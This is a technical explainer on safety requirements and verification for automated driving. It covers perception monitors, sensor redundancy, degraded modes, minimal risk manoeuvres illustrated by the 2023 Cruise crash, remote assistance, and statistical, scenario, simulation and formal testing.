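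**Missed objects.** Some monitors are designed to predict the detector's mistakes directly. The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares a detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects an image if the two don't match. When the monitor's false-alarm rate was 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. This test used everyday photographs. In pictures with rain, snow or fog, the detector found only 71.4% of the people in the accepted images.

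The monitor improves recall by rejecting images in which the detector would probably fail, not by finding the people the detector missed. A requirement must therefore also limit how many images the monitor may reject and specify what the car does when it rejects one.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitor a lidar detector. Their monitor summarises activity in the detector's early layers and examines four successive summaries, which cover 1.5 seconds. It should raise an alarm if the detector has missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. On 6,019 test frames, of which 15% contained such a miss, the results were:

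| Share of bad frames detected | False alarms among good frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80% setting, 1,000 frames would produce about 122 correct alarms and 425 false ones. The frames are half a second apart, so a car that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supporting signal that needs little computation, and these figures support using it in that role.

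The detector's own confidence was even less useful as an alarm. It ranked frames worse than chance, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, some of which the detector finds with high confidence. A requirement such as "slow down when detector confidence is low" would therefore do little to protect people the detector has missed completely.

**Disagreeing sensors.** If the camera detects another car and the radar does not, the system must work out which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from the previous ones. If the camera data differ sharply from the prediction while the radar data match it, the camera is more likely to be wrong. This is still a proposal, and an unexpected event, such as a child running out from behind a van, would also differ from the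 prediction. The system should treat the disputed space as occupied until it has resolved the disagreement.

**Leaving the ODD.** *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines this case for automated trucks that drive between depots. The truck must classify conditions such as snowfall correctly, recognise that they are outside the ODD, and then begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. One proposed indicator is the share of snowfall that the truck fails to detect. Engineers must also specify whether that share counts images or whole snowstorms, because a monitor that misses 5% of images in every storm will still detect each storm almost at once, while one that misses 5% of storms entirely will let the truck drive through them.

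**Unsafe paths.** A monitor can also check the planned motion. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a supervisor for a model that turns images and language into driving actions. The supervisor can hand control to a simpler controller, but it never did so in the benchmark, so the test provided no evidence about the handover. Its measured effect came entirely from limiting steering and throttle during normal driving.

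### Why separate channels fail together

A second channel gives a monitor something to compare with the first. Trapp, for example, proposes checking a person detector with a second system that looks for body parts. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using diverse channels but warn engineers not to assume that the channels fail independently.

Two channels can fail together because they share a cause, such as a power supply, a fault in the training labels or a dirty windscreen. But they can also fail together without sharing any defect, simply because some scenes are hard for both. Suppose two detectors each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in easy scenes and 20% in hard ones, and one scene in 100 is hard. Each misses about 0.3% overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in about 112,000 cases. Even if they are independent within each type of scene, the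 chance that both miss is:

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0004

This is once in about 2,500 cases, or 45 times as often. Almost all joint misses occur in the hard scenes, so a test on mostly easy scenes will greatly overstate the benefit of the second detector.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found in preliminary experiments that engineers cannot assume neural networks are independent, even if the networks use different sources of data. These results do not apply directly to sensors as different as a camera and a radar. An earlier survey, *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), calls for a systematic argument that no situation within the ODD will cause every channel to fail. This standard is hard to meet on public roads, where nobody can list all the situations.

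Bloomfield and colleagues add that it matters whether the channels fail in the same way. If the camera places a cyclist on the left and the lidar places the cyclist on the right, the car can at least detect the conflict and slow down. If both miss the cyclist, comparing them won't reveal the error. Requirements should therefore limit identical failures more strictly than conflicting ones.

### Deciding when to take over

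A car that reacts to every alarm will brake too often, but waiting for confirmation delays its reaction. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of bad frames and raises a false alarm on 50% of good ones. If frames were independent, requiring four alarms in a row would cut false alarms to 6% but also cut detection to 41%. In practice, alarms tend to persist from frame to frame, so engineers have to measure the detection and false-alarm rates on continuous driving.

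Argus, the monitor that Wang and colleagues built for end-to-end models, bases its decisions on short records of recent alarms. It predicts where the car and other road users will be over the next 3 seconds and looks for three hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal, and stalling where the car has no reason to stop. The steps are:

1. For each of the first two hazards, a takeover buffer holds the last five results. Argus takes control when four of them show the hazard. A separate buffer for stalling must be completely full of alarms.
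2. While in control, Argus plans a path around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with a conventional car-following formula.
3. A recovery buffer records whether the model's new paths would be safe. Argus returns control after 20 safe results in a row.

The paper's takeover rule probably means at least four alarms out of five. Its wording requires the number of alarms to "exceed" the threshold of four, which would mean all five, but the paper also tests a threshold of five, which the car could then never exceed.

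The simulation runs at 20 frames per second, so four results take 0.2 seconds and 20 take one second. But on the researchers' computers, the monitor needed about 365 milliseconds per frame when it worked from camera images. At that rate, four results would take about 1.5 seconds, and a taxi at 50 km/h would travel about 20 metres in that time. The requirement should therefore give the limit in seconds and name the hardware the monitor runs on.

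Wang and colleagues tested Argus with three end-to-end models, TCP, UniAD and VAD, on two simulation benchmarks. Bench2Drive has 220 routes built around 44 kinds of hazard, and the other benchmark has 20 much longer routes. The driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for violations.

| Model | Driving score on Bench2Drive | Bench2Drive routes completed in time without a violation | Driving score on long routes |
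|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.3 → 60.2 | 15% → 33% | 0.84 → 1.56 |
| UniAD | 44.6 → 68.6 | 14% → 40% | 0.50 → 2.11 |
| VAD | 43.3 → 67.0 | 17% → 39% | 0.37 → 1.60 |

According to its published results, Argus raised the driving score by 150.30% on average and prevented 64.38% of violations. The 150.30% is the mean of a 53.88% gain on Bench2Drive and a 246.72% gain on the long routes. The long-route gain looks large only because the original scores were below 1 out of 100. No model completed a long route without a violation, with or without Argus. The Bench2Drive gain is more meaningful, but the cars still failed on about 63% of those routes.

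The 64.38% reduction is the mean of six reductions, one for each type of violation on each benchmark, so stalls count as much as collisions. On Bench2Drive, collisions fell by 51%, from between 8 and 11 per kilometre to between 4 and 5. The routes are deliberately dangerous, so these rates should not be expected on ordinary roads. Still, results from a car that collides every 200 to 250 metres are a poor basis for predicting how much Argus would help a good driving system. A better system would leave fewer mistakes to correct, while unnecessary takeovers may continue. About 36% of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary, and 6% of violations occurred without a takeover.

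Argus builds its own picture of the scene, but it uses the same kind of camera images as the driving model, so mud on a lens could cause both to fail. When Argus was given perfect information from the simulator, no stop signals were missed, but collisions on Bench2Drive fell only from about 4.8 to 4.1 per kilometre. Perception errors therefore explain only part of the remaining collisions in these tests. The experiment did not include sensor faults, where shared errors would matter most.

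The paper also offers a formal guarantee that the car stays safe under Argus if perception is accurate. The car-following formula uses a braking deceleration of 20 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. Engineers would have to replace this value and repeat the tests before relying on the guarantee for a real car.

### Degraded modes and the speed cap

Engineers often ask for a system to be "fail-operational" or "fail-safe" after a fault, but they use these terms inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2022) distinguishes the terms by whether the system is safe, whether it still performs its function and how well. It defines a safe state as one without unreasonable risk.

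| Class | Safe? | Still performs its function? | Illustrative taxi with a blocked camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, with at least nominal performance | A second camera gives the same range, and the taxi drives on as before |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, with lower performance | The taxi continues at a lower speed |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | The taxi stops in a lay-by and stays there |
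| Fail-unsafe | No | Possibly | The taxi keeps its speed, or stops in an unlit motorway lane |

The class depends on where engineers draw the system boundary. In an example from Stolte and colleagues, two motors steer the wheels, and a faulty motor is fail-safe because it switches itself off. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can provide all the required force, or fail-degraded if that motor can provide only enough to steer safely with reduced performance.

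The class also applies only to a specific combination of faults. A taxi may be fail-degraded after losing a camera but fail-unsafe after losing both a camera and its lidar. Twenty possible faults form 190 pairs, so "the taxi must be fail-operational" is an incomplete requirement until engineers list the combinations it covers. The definitions also assume an adequate specification, so they do not help with a detector that misses a pedestrian when nothing has failed.

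A fail-degraded taxi needs a limit on what it may still do. The most useful is a speed cap like the one for the muddy camera, which keeps the stopping distance within the taxi's reliable sight. For any trustworthy sight *d*, response time *t* and braking *b*, the speed *v* must satisfy:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*

With 60 metres of trustworthy sight, a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the cap is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. At that speed, the taxi covers 10 metres before it brakes and 50 metres while braking. Other values give:

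| Trustworthy sight | Response time | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 80 km/h |
| 60 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 72 km/h |
| 60 m | 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 66 km/h |
| 60 m | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 63 km/h |
| 30 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 49 km/h |
| 15 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 33 km/h |

A cap of this kind is better than a fixed reduction. The supervisor in *Causal Scene Narration* lowers the speed by 40% after a takeover, for example from 72 to 43 km/h. That is unnecessarily slow if visibility is still 60 metres and too fast if it is only 15. The supervisor also sets a following distance of 5 metres, but at 30 km/h the RSS formula would require about 12 metres, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds and the same braking as for the 25-metre gap at 50 km/h.

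The speed cap depends on an accurate estimate of how far the taxi can see. Suppose the taxi reports 60 metres but can detect a pedestrian only at 45. Driving at the 72 km/h cap and braking at 4 m/s², it would hit a stationary person at 39 km/h. To stop in time, it would have to brake at 5.7 m/s². Engineers should therefore calculate the cap using a braking value below the car's maximum, and require the range estimate to be too short rather than too long when it is wrong.

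The formula also assumes a stationary obstacle. On a road too narrow for two cars, an oncoming car needs part of the same 60 metres to stop. If both cars drive at the same speed and brake equally well, each has 30 metres, and the cap falls to 49 km/h. Accounting for people who step out from the side requires the separate planning assumptions about who may enter the road.

Trapp's safety architecture can make the change of speed less abrupt. Its safety part outputs an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of a simple alarm, so the part that provides the service can start slowing the car before an intervention is necessary. For the muddy taxi, the value might rise as the lens gets dirtier, though the cap would still apply at every value.

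### When pulling over makes things worse

If the taxi cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expresses the aim mathematically as a requirement that, for some finite time *K*, the vehicle remains in a safe state at every step up to *K* and in a minimal risk condition from *K* onwards. The vehicle must therefore be safe at every moment on its way to the side of the road, as well as after it gets there.

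A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen otherwise. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
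| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h and wrongly classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her along |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect, with the taxi already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode |
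| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest, with a rear wheel on at least one of her legs |

The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, and might have continued for 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries. Investigators found no hardware or software failure. The taxi had lost track of her, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and then carried out a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

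In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise acknowledged that pulling over instead of staying still could increase the risk of injury. The November 2023 recall covered 950 vehicles. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that, without the software update, its taxis might have had a similar crash causing serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 30 km/h, that is between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 20 to 190 times the 10⁻⁸ per hour that the invented taxi operator allows for all dangerous failures combined.

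Koopman argues that a taxi should not move until it has established where all vulnerable road users are, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote assistance would have been justified. Requirements for the manoeuvre might therefore include:

- After any contact that may have involved a person, the taxi must remain stationary until it has located everyone nearby or a human with a live view has confirmed that it can move.
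- If the taxi loses track of a person within 5 metres, it must assume that the person is still there.
- If the taxi meets unexplained resistance while pulling over, it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder within 0.5 seconds.

The wheel-slip check that ended the dragging resembles the last requirement. It had no information about a pedestrian, but it responded to an effect that many unforeseen events could have. However, the stop was too slow. One of the two investigation reports describes the degraded mode as triggering an "immediate stop", but the taxi slowed gradually and took another 3 seconds to stop. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in less than one second, even from 12 km/h.

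Requiring a taxi to stay put also creates risks, for example if it is on fire or has stopped on a railway crossing, so engineers have to write exceptions. They also have to set a limit on false collision alarms, since a taxi that mistakes a pothole for a person will block its lane. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's taxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. If so, pressure to restore traffic flow helped produce a manoeuvre without adequate limits on the harm it could do.

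Requirements also need to limit stopping directly in the lane. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, cite simulations by several members of their group in which a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line. They tried various braking rates and reaction times for the driver behind and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) also cites findings that the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affect safety after a fault.

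*Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) suggests that the ODD should perhaps exclude stretches of road where a fault would leave the car stopped at an unacceptable risk, even if the car can handle them when everything works. A long bridge without a shoulder might be such a place.

### Requirements for remote assistance

A remote assistant gives advice while the vehicle controls its own speed and steering. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) argues that assistance is less sensitive to delays, both in the network and in the person's grasp of the situation, and allows one person to help several vehicles. But the service still depends on people and a radio connection, so it needs requirements of its own. The following are invented:

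| Risk | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| The connection fails | The taxi must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without it at every point of an assisted manoeuvre |
| The picture is old | The taxi must reject an instruction if the assistant's latest image was more than 0.5 seconds old |
| The assistant makes a mistake | The taxi must keep its own collision check active |
| Too many taxis call | With 100 simultaneous calls, taxis in live lanes must get an answer within 60 seconds |
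| Nobody answers | After 60 seconds, the taxi must carry out a fallback that needs no help |

The first requirement, proposed by Brettin and colleagues, is to allow remote operation only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Suppose a remote operator is guiding a car through a construction site outside its ODD and the connection fails. The operator can no longer help, and the car's normal fallback may not work outside the ODD. Requiring a dedicated system is more practical than requiring a connection that never fails, though the system needs its own sensing and tests.

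Delays matter even when the vehicle does the driving. An assistant who approves a turn across traffic on a two-second-old image may not see a car about to enter the junction. The time limit must also include the queue, the connection and the time the assistant needs to understand the scene. In the Cruise crash, staff connected quickly, within 5 seconds, but the taxi did not wait for them.

When assistants are overloaded, the order in which they answer calls matters. Suppose 30 taxis call two assistants, who need one minute per call, and three of the taxis are standing in live lanes. If the assistants answer in order of arrival, one of those three may wait almost 15 minutes. If they answer those three first, all three get an answer within 2 minutes. *FleetAgent* (2026) addresses this problem by using compact messages from each vehicle to identify which ones probably need an operator. Prioritising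 does not shorten the total queue, so an event like the San Francisco power cut also requires taxis that request help less often or can leave the road without it.

Kröger and Brettin doubt that remote operators can make up for every weakness of the automated system. An operator may have little to do for hours and then suddenly have to assess an unfamiliar situation, sometimes with incomplete data from the faulty vehicle. They expect operators to make errors, at least until they gain experience. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) analysed public reports of stopped automated vehicles and found that the vehicles cannot reliably interpret instructions from people at the scene. A remote assistant should therefore be able to speak with police or firefighters through the vehicle.

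### Returning to normal service

The rules cover how a vehicle leaves a minimal risk condition in much less detail than how it reaches one. Kröger and Brettin list almost 30 possible reasons for such a stop and find that neither the regulations nor the standards specify in detail how the vehicle resumes driving. EU law lets the vehicle rely on its own checks, but ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction. This requirement can keep a large fleet stopped long after conditions improve. If 1,000 taxis stop in a storm and 20 assistants need one minute to release each taxi, releasing them all takes 50 minutes.

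The operator can leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic, or move it slowly to a better place. On a motorway, the operator has a strong reason to move a vehicle out of a live lane, but the vehicle could swerve or lose its connection on the way to the shoulder. A vehicle already on the shoulder may be safer waiting for a tow truck than rejoining fast traffic, even if its fault has cleared. The condition for returning a vehicle to traffic should therefore cover the risk of the manoeuvre as well as the state of the vehicle.

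A degraded mode during driving needs a similar condition. If the taxi returned to normal speed at the first clear image, it could switch between modes with every splash. In a test on 10 routes with UniAD, Argus achieved a driving score of 75 when it handed back control after 10 safe results, 84 after 20 and 80 after 40. Ten routes are too few to set a value, but the results suggest that a handover can come too late as well as too early. A long record of safe results also proves little if the monitor cannot detect the fault.

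*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks a recovery path before following it, watches for new hazards on the way, and returns to normal control only when the usual planner again proposes an acceptable path. If no path passes, the car brakes, although the braking has not passed the same check. Engineers should write a separate requirement for this braking, since the car will use it in situations that the other plans could not handle.

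The number of returns also needs a limit. If the muddy taxi's camera fails again within minutes of the washer clearing its lens, the washer has probably not removed the cause. The invented requirement allows two returns per trip. After a third failure, the taxi would keep to its speed cap for the rest of the trip and then go to the depot for inspection.

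## Checking safety requirements before release

Before its taxis carry passengers, an operator needs evidence that they meet these requirements, and no single kind of test can supply all of it. A day of test driving may reveal needless braking, but it will almost certainly not reveal a failure that occurs once in 100 million hours. Each kind of requirement needs its own check:

| Requirement | Check | What a pass shows |
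|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour | Failure-free driving, or a calculation from component tests | The rate is below the limit, at a stated confidence, for this software in these conditions |
| Detector precision above 0.995 | Labelled test data | The detector is precise enough on inputs like those in the data |
| Safe behaviour in a given situation | Scenario tests in simulation and on a track | The car handled the particular cases tested |
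| A rule that must always hold, such as a following distance | Automated search for violations | The search found no violation |
| The same rule, under stated assumptions | Formal proof | The rule holds in every case the model covers, if the assumptions are true |

### How much testing is enough

The simplest statistical test is a period of driving without failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of driving *t* hours without one is e^(−λ*t*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers must drive for so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

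*t* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour requires 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving. The hypothetical fleet of 4,000 taxis would need about 20 years to drive that long, and a single failure would extend the test to 32 years. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, raising the confidence level to 99.99% increases the factor of 3 only to about 9. The paper's lowest cost estimate for demonstrating safe perception by direct testing is still more than a trillion euros.

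Published estimates of the test distance needed for fatal crashes are just as discouraging. *Certified Control* (2021) estimates that a fleet must drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers in the United States. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates 844 million failure-free miles for a fatal crash rate half that of human drivers, but half of this distance comes from a safety factor of 2 in the formula. *Certified Control* also says that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. This is reasonable for a retrained detector, though it may be too strict for a spelling correction on the passenger's screen.

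Checking requirements on components takes much less data. To show with 95% confidence that the lane detector's precision is above 0.995, engineers need 598 independent detections, all of them correct, because 598 is the smallest *n* for which 0.995*ⁿ* is below 5%. If one detection is false, they need about 950. Allowing no errors also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a precision of 0.999 makes only a fifth of the permitted errors, but has a 45% chance of making at least one in 598 detections. A developer should therefore plan a larger test that tolerates a few errors.

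*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) combines two such tests. One bounds how often obstacles appear on the road, and the other bounds how often perception misses one. Suppose the limit is one missed obstacle per million kilometres. Testing this directly takes 3 million kilometres without a miss. Engineers could instead show that obstacles appear less than once per 100 kilometres and that perception misses fewer than one in 10,000. If they show each with 97.5% confidence, they can be at least 95% confident of both. The first claim takes a few thousand kilometres of driving if obstacles actually appear once per 200 kilometres. The second takes about 37,000 obstacles without a miss, which developers can collect on test tracks as well as roads, but the calculation is valid only if the test obstacles are as hard to detect as those on the road.

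Testing for joint failures of two sensors still takes a lot of data. In the earlier risk budget, the camera misses one pedestrian in 50,000. Showing that the lidar detects at least 99% of the pedestrians the camera misses requires 299 camera misses, which would take about 15 million pedestrians to collect. Engineers can collect these misses sooner by searching for conditions in which the camera often misses pedestrians, but they must then estimate how common those conditions are.

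### Why neighbouring frames count for little

The lane camera takes 100 frames a second, so it could produce 598 detections in six seconds. They would all come from the same 190 metres of road, with the same paint in the same light. If the detector finds the lane correctly in the first frame, it can probably do so in the others, so the later frames add little evidence about how it performs on other roads.

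A common rule of thumb shows how little. If a stretch of road provides *m* frames, and the correlation between errors in any two of them is *r*, the frames are worth about this many independent ones:

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If a stretch has 100 frames and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it counts as only two independent frames, so 598 independent detections require about 300 stretches. If the errors are fully correlated, each stretch counts as one frame. Stretches can also resemble each other, for example if the developer recorded them all on one sunny afternoon. The safest approach is to count each stretch as one trial and spread the stretches over different roads, days and weather.

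Video is still useful for measuring how long errors last. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate only up to about 75%, then levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short. A test report should therefore give the longest gap as well as the share of frames with a correct detection.

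### From a description to a test case

Scenario testing concentrates on situations that matter instead of waiting for them to occur. Engineers commonly describe a scenario at three levels:

| Level | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as the taxi approaches |
| Logical | Parameters and their ranges | Taxi at 20 to 50 km/h, pedestrian at 0.5 to 3 m/s, first visible 5 to 60 metres away |
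| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Taxi at 42 km/h, pedestrian at 1.4 m/s, first visible 27 metres away |

Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a finding that the literature defines "scene", "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently, so a test plan should state its own definitions.

A logical scenario contains far more concrete scenarios than anyone can run. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 tests and eight give 100 million. One remedy is a covering array, which Tuncali and colleagues use for parameters with a few discrete values, such as vehicle type. Four parameters with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of values from any two parameters. These tests will reveal a failure that always occurs in rain at night, but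 they may miss one that occurs only when a pedestrian is also wearing a dark coat.

Situation coverage measures how many combinations of conditions the tests have included. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on a warehouse robot. Four yes-or-no conditions define 16 situations: whether the robot is passing through a door, whether an obstacle is in its path, whether a person is nearby and whether another robot is nearby. The method then uses test data to estimate the probability that, at each step, the robot stays in its current situation, moves to another or fails. A model checker, a program that analyses all possible sequences of these steps, calculates the chance of failure within the next nine steps.

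Counting failures in each situation separately would miss part of the risk. In an empty aisle, the robot has a 1% chance of failure per step, or about 9% over nine steps. The model gives 20% because the robot may leave the empty aisle and meet another robot, which raises the chance of failure to 7.6% per step.

The figures are not credible as measurements. The situation with an obstacle, a person and another robot comes out as the safest, at 11%. Proma and colleagues present the case as a preliminary assessment, and they assume that four situations never occurred in testing. In all four, the robot passes through a door with an obstacle in its path. The method drops untested situations from the model, which leaves 12, so the chance of failure in those four no longer affects the result. For a road vehicle, it would be safer to count every untested situation as a failure until someone tests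 it or excludes it from the ODD.

Adding detail to a grid quickly increases the number of situations to test. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* sorts causes of camera degradation into five groups, such as ageing, use and environment. Once impossible combinations are removed, the groups contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Testing each group separately covers 252 situations, but combining the groups would give more than 80 million. Separate testing is feasible, but it misses combinations across groups, such as a scratched lens in poor light. *Targeting the Right Situations* (2026), which concerns autonomous mining drones, proposes testing the riskiest situations first. This finds serious faults early, but engineers cannot use the share of failed tests as a failure rate, because the selection favours difficult cases.

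### Searching for violations

A computer can also search for failures directly. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, as they do the traffic rules for planning, and calculate how close each simulated run comes to violating it. For a following distance, this margin is the smallest value during the run of the actual gap minus the required gap, so a negative margin means a violation. If the margin is 6 metres when the car ahead brakes gently and 2 metres when it accelerates and then brakes hard, the computer tries stronger versions of the second manoeuvre.

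Tuncali and colleagues apply this to the whole loop of sensors, planner and vehicle. Their search changes the scene, such as the path of another vehicle, and can look specifically for cases in which a sensor error leads to a collision. Much of the earlier work altered individual images until a network misclassified them, but such an error may have no effect on the car, which receives another image a fraction of a second later.

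In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA use simulation to find out how much perception error a car can tolerate in a given scenario. They add errors to the positions and speeds that the planner receives and record which sequences of errors still leave the car safe. The boundary between safe and unsafe sequences becomes a requirement on perception, which engineers can trace back to a driving situation. The number of possible sequences is huge, because a 10-second scenario with ten steps a second has 100 values for a single error in one object's position. The researchers therefore propose skipping physically impossible errors and objects too far away to hit.

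A violation found by a search is strong evidence that the driving function fails a requirement, because anyone can replay it. A search that finds no violations is much weaker evidence that the function meets the requirement, since a longer search or a different starting point might have found one. Search results also don't provide a failure rate. If 40 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, 4% is not an estimate of the collision rate in ordinary driving, because the search selects for dangerous runs.

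### Checking the simulator

All of this depends on the simulator. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated and real tests using a small model car on indoor tracks. One driving system was modular and used lidar, and the other was an end-to-end network that used a camera. Both passed every test on an easy course. On harder tests, the numbers of failed runs were:

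| Test | Real car and sensors | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the same course, full simulation missed the modular system's failures and showed failures for the end-to-end system that did not occur in reality. To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight real runs, so the fault was in perception. The simulation had missed this fault because its sensor data was unrealistically clean.

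The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. With the same throttle commands it travelled 30% further, and in left turns its turning radius was 45% too small. Using the real car with simulated sensor data removed most of these differences but did not reliably predict failures, so realistic sensor data mattered more than realistic motion in these tests.

The modular system failed only four times, all in the real runs. If it had been equally likely to fail in simulation and reality, this would still have happened about 4% of the time. The results also come from a model car in a room, and the gaps between simulation and reality may be quite different for a full-size taxi on a wet street. But the comparison shows that validating a simulator involves running the same system through the same scenario in simulation and reality, and comparing the sensor data, the car's movement and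 the result.

Few studies compare all of these. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found only 61 that used measures from more than one of four families, which cover perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only three used all four. The review recommends publishing the full table of simulated and real verdicts, because a single agreement figure can mislead. In an invented set of 200 scenarios, the table might be:

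| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 180 | 6 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 10 | 4 |

The simulator missed six of the ten real failures and raised ten false alarms. It agreed with the real tests in 92% of scenarios, but a program that always printed "pass" would have agreed in 95%. Missed failures create false confidence, and false alarms waste engineers' time, so a requirement on the simulator should limit each kind of error separately.

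An imperfect simulator can reduce the amount of real testing needed. Sim2Val, which Lambertenghi and colleagues cite, measures how simulated and real results vary together in paired runs and uses this to improve the estimate of real performance. In the ideal case, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of real runs needed for a given precision by about 80%, while a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%. The method works well for quantities that vary in every run, such as the distance to a pedestrian. It cannot do much for a failure that occurs once in 100 million hours, because there will be no real failures to compare with the simulated ones.

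### What a proof can cover

Formal verification replaces samples with a mathematical proof that a property holds in every case a model allows. The proof for the RSS following distance, for example, takes the distance and speed of the car ahead as given, but a camera and a neural network have to supply them, and nobody can write an equation for every possible image.

A perception contract bridges this gap by limiting what perception may output for each true state of the car. It applies to a set of safe states and a stated range of environments, and it has to meet two conditions:

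- **Conformance:** in every safe state and every stated environment, the real perception system's output falls within the limits.
- **Correctness:** from every safe state, any output within the limits leads the controller to an action that keeps the car in the safe states.

The second condition is a matter of mathematics. Suppose a car must stay within 0.8 metres of the lane centre. At each step, its controller corrects half of the offset that perception reports, while wind and bends can push the car up to 0.3 metres sideways. The contract allows perception an error of at most 0.2 metres. In the worst case, the next offset is:

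0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8 metres

The car therefore never leaves the safe states, however many steps it takes. The calculation contains no images and stays valid when developers retrain the network. Under the contract, they only have to use test data to check again that the network's errors stay within 0.2 metres, rather than reassess the whole vehicle.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses such contracts while the car is driving. The car's true state is unknown, so the method estimates all the states that could have produced perception's output, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were true. For example, if the camera reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 metres, the controller uses 22.

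The researchers tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the learned detectors, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and in the other 45 the car left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the driving time.

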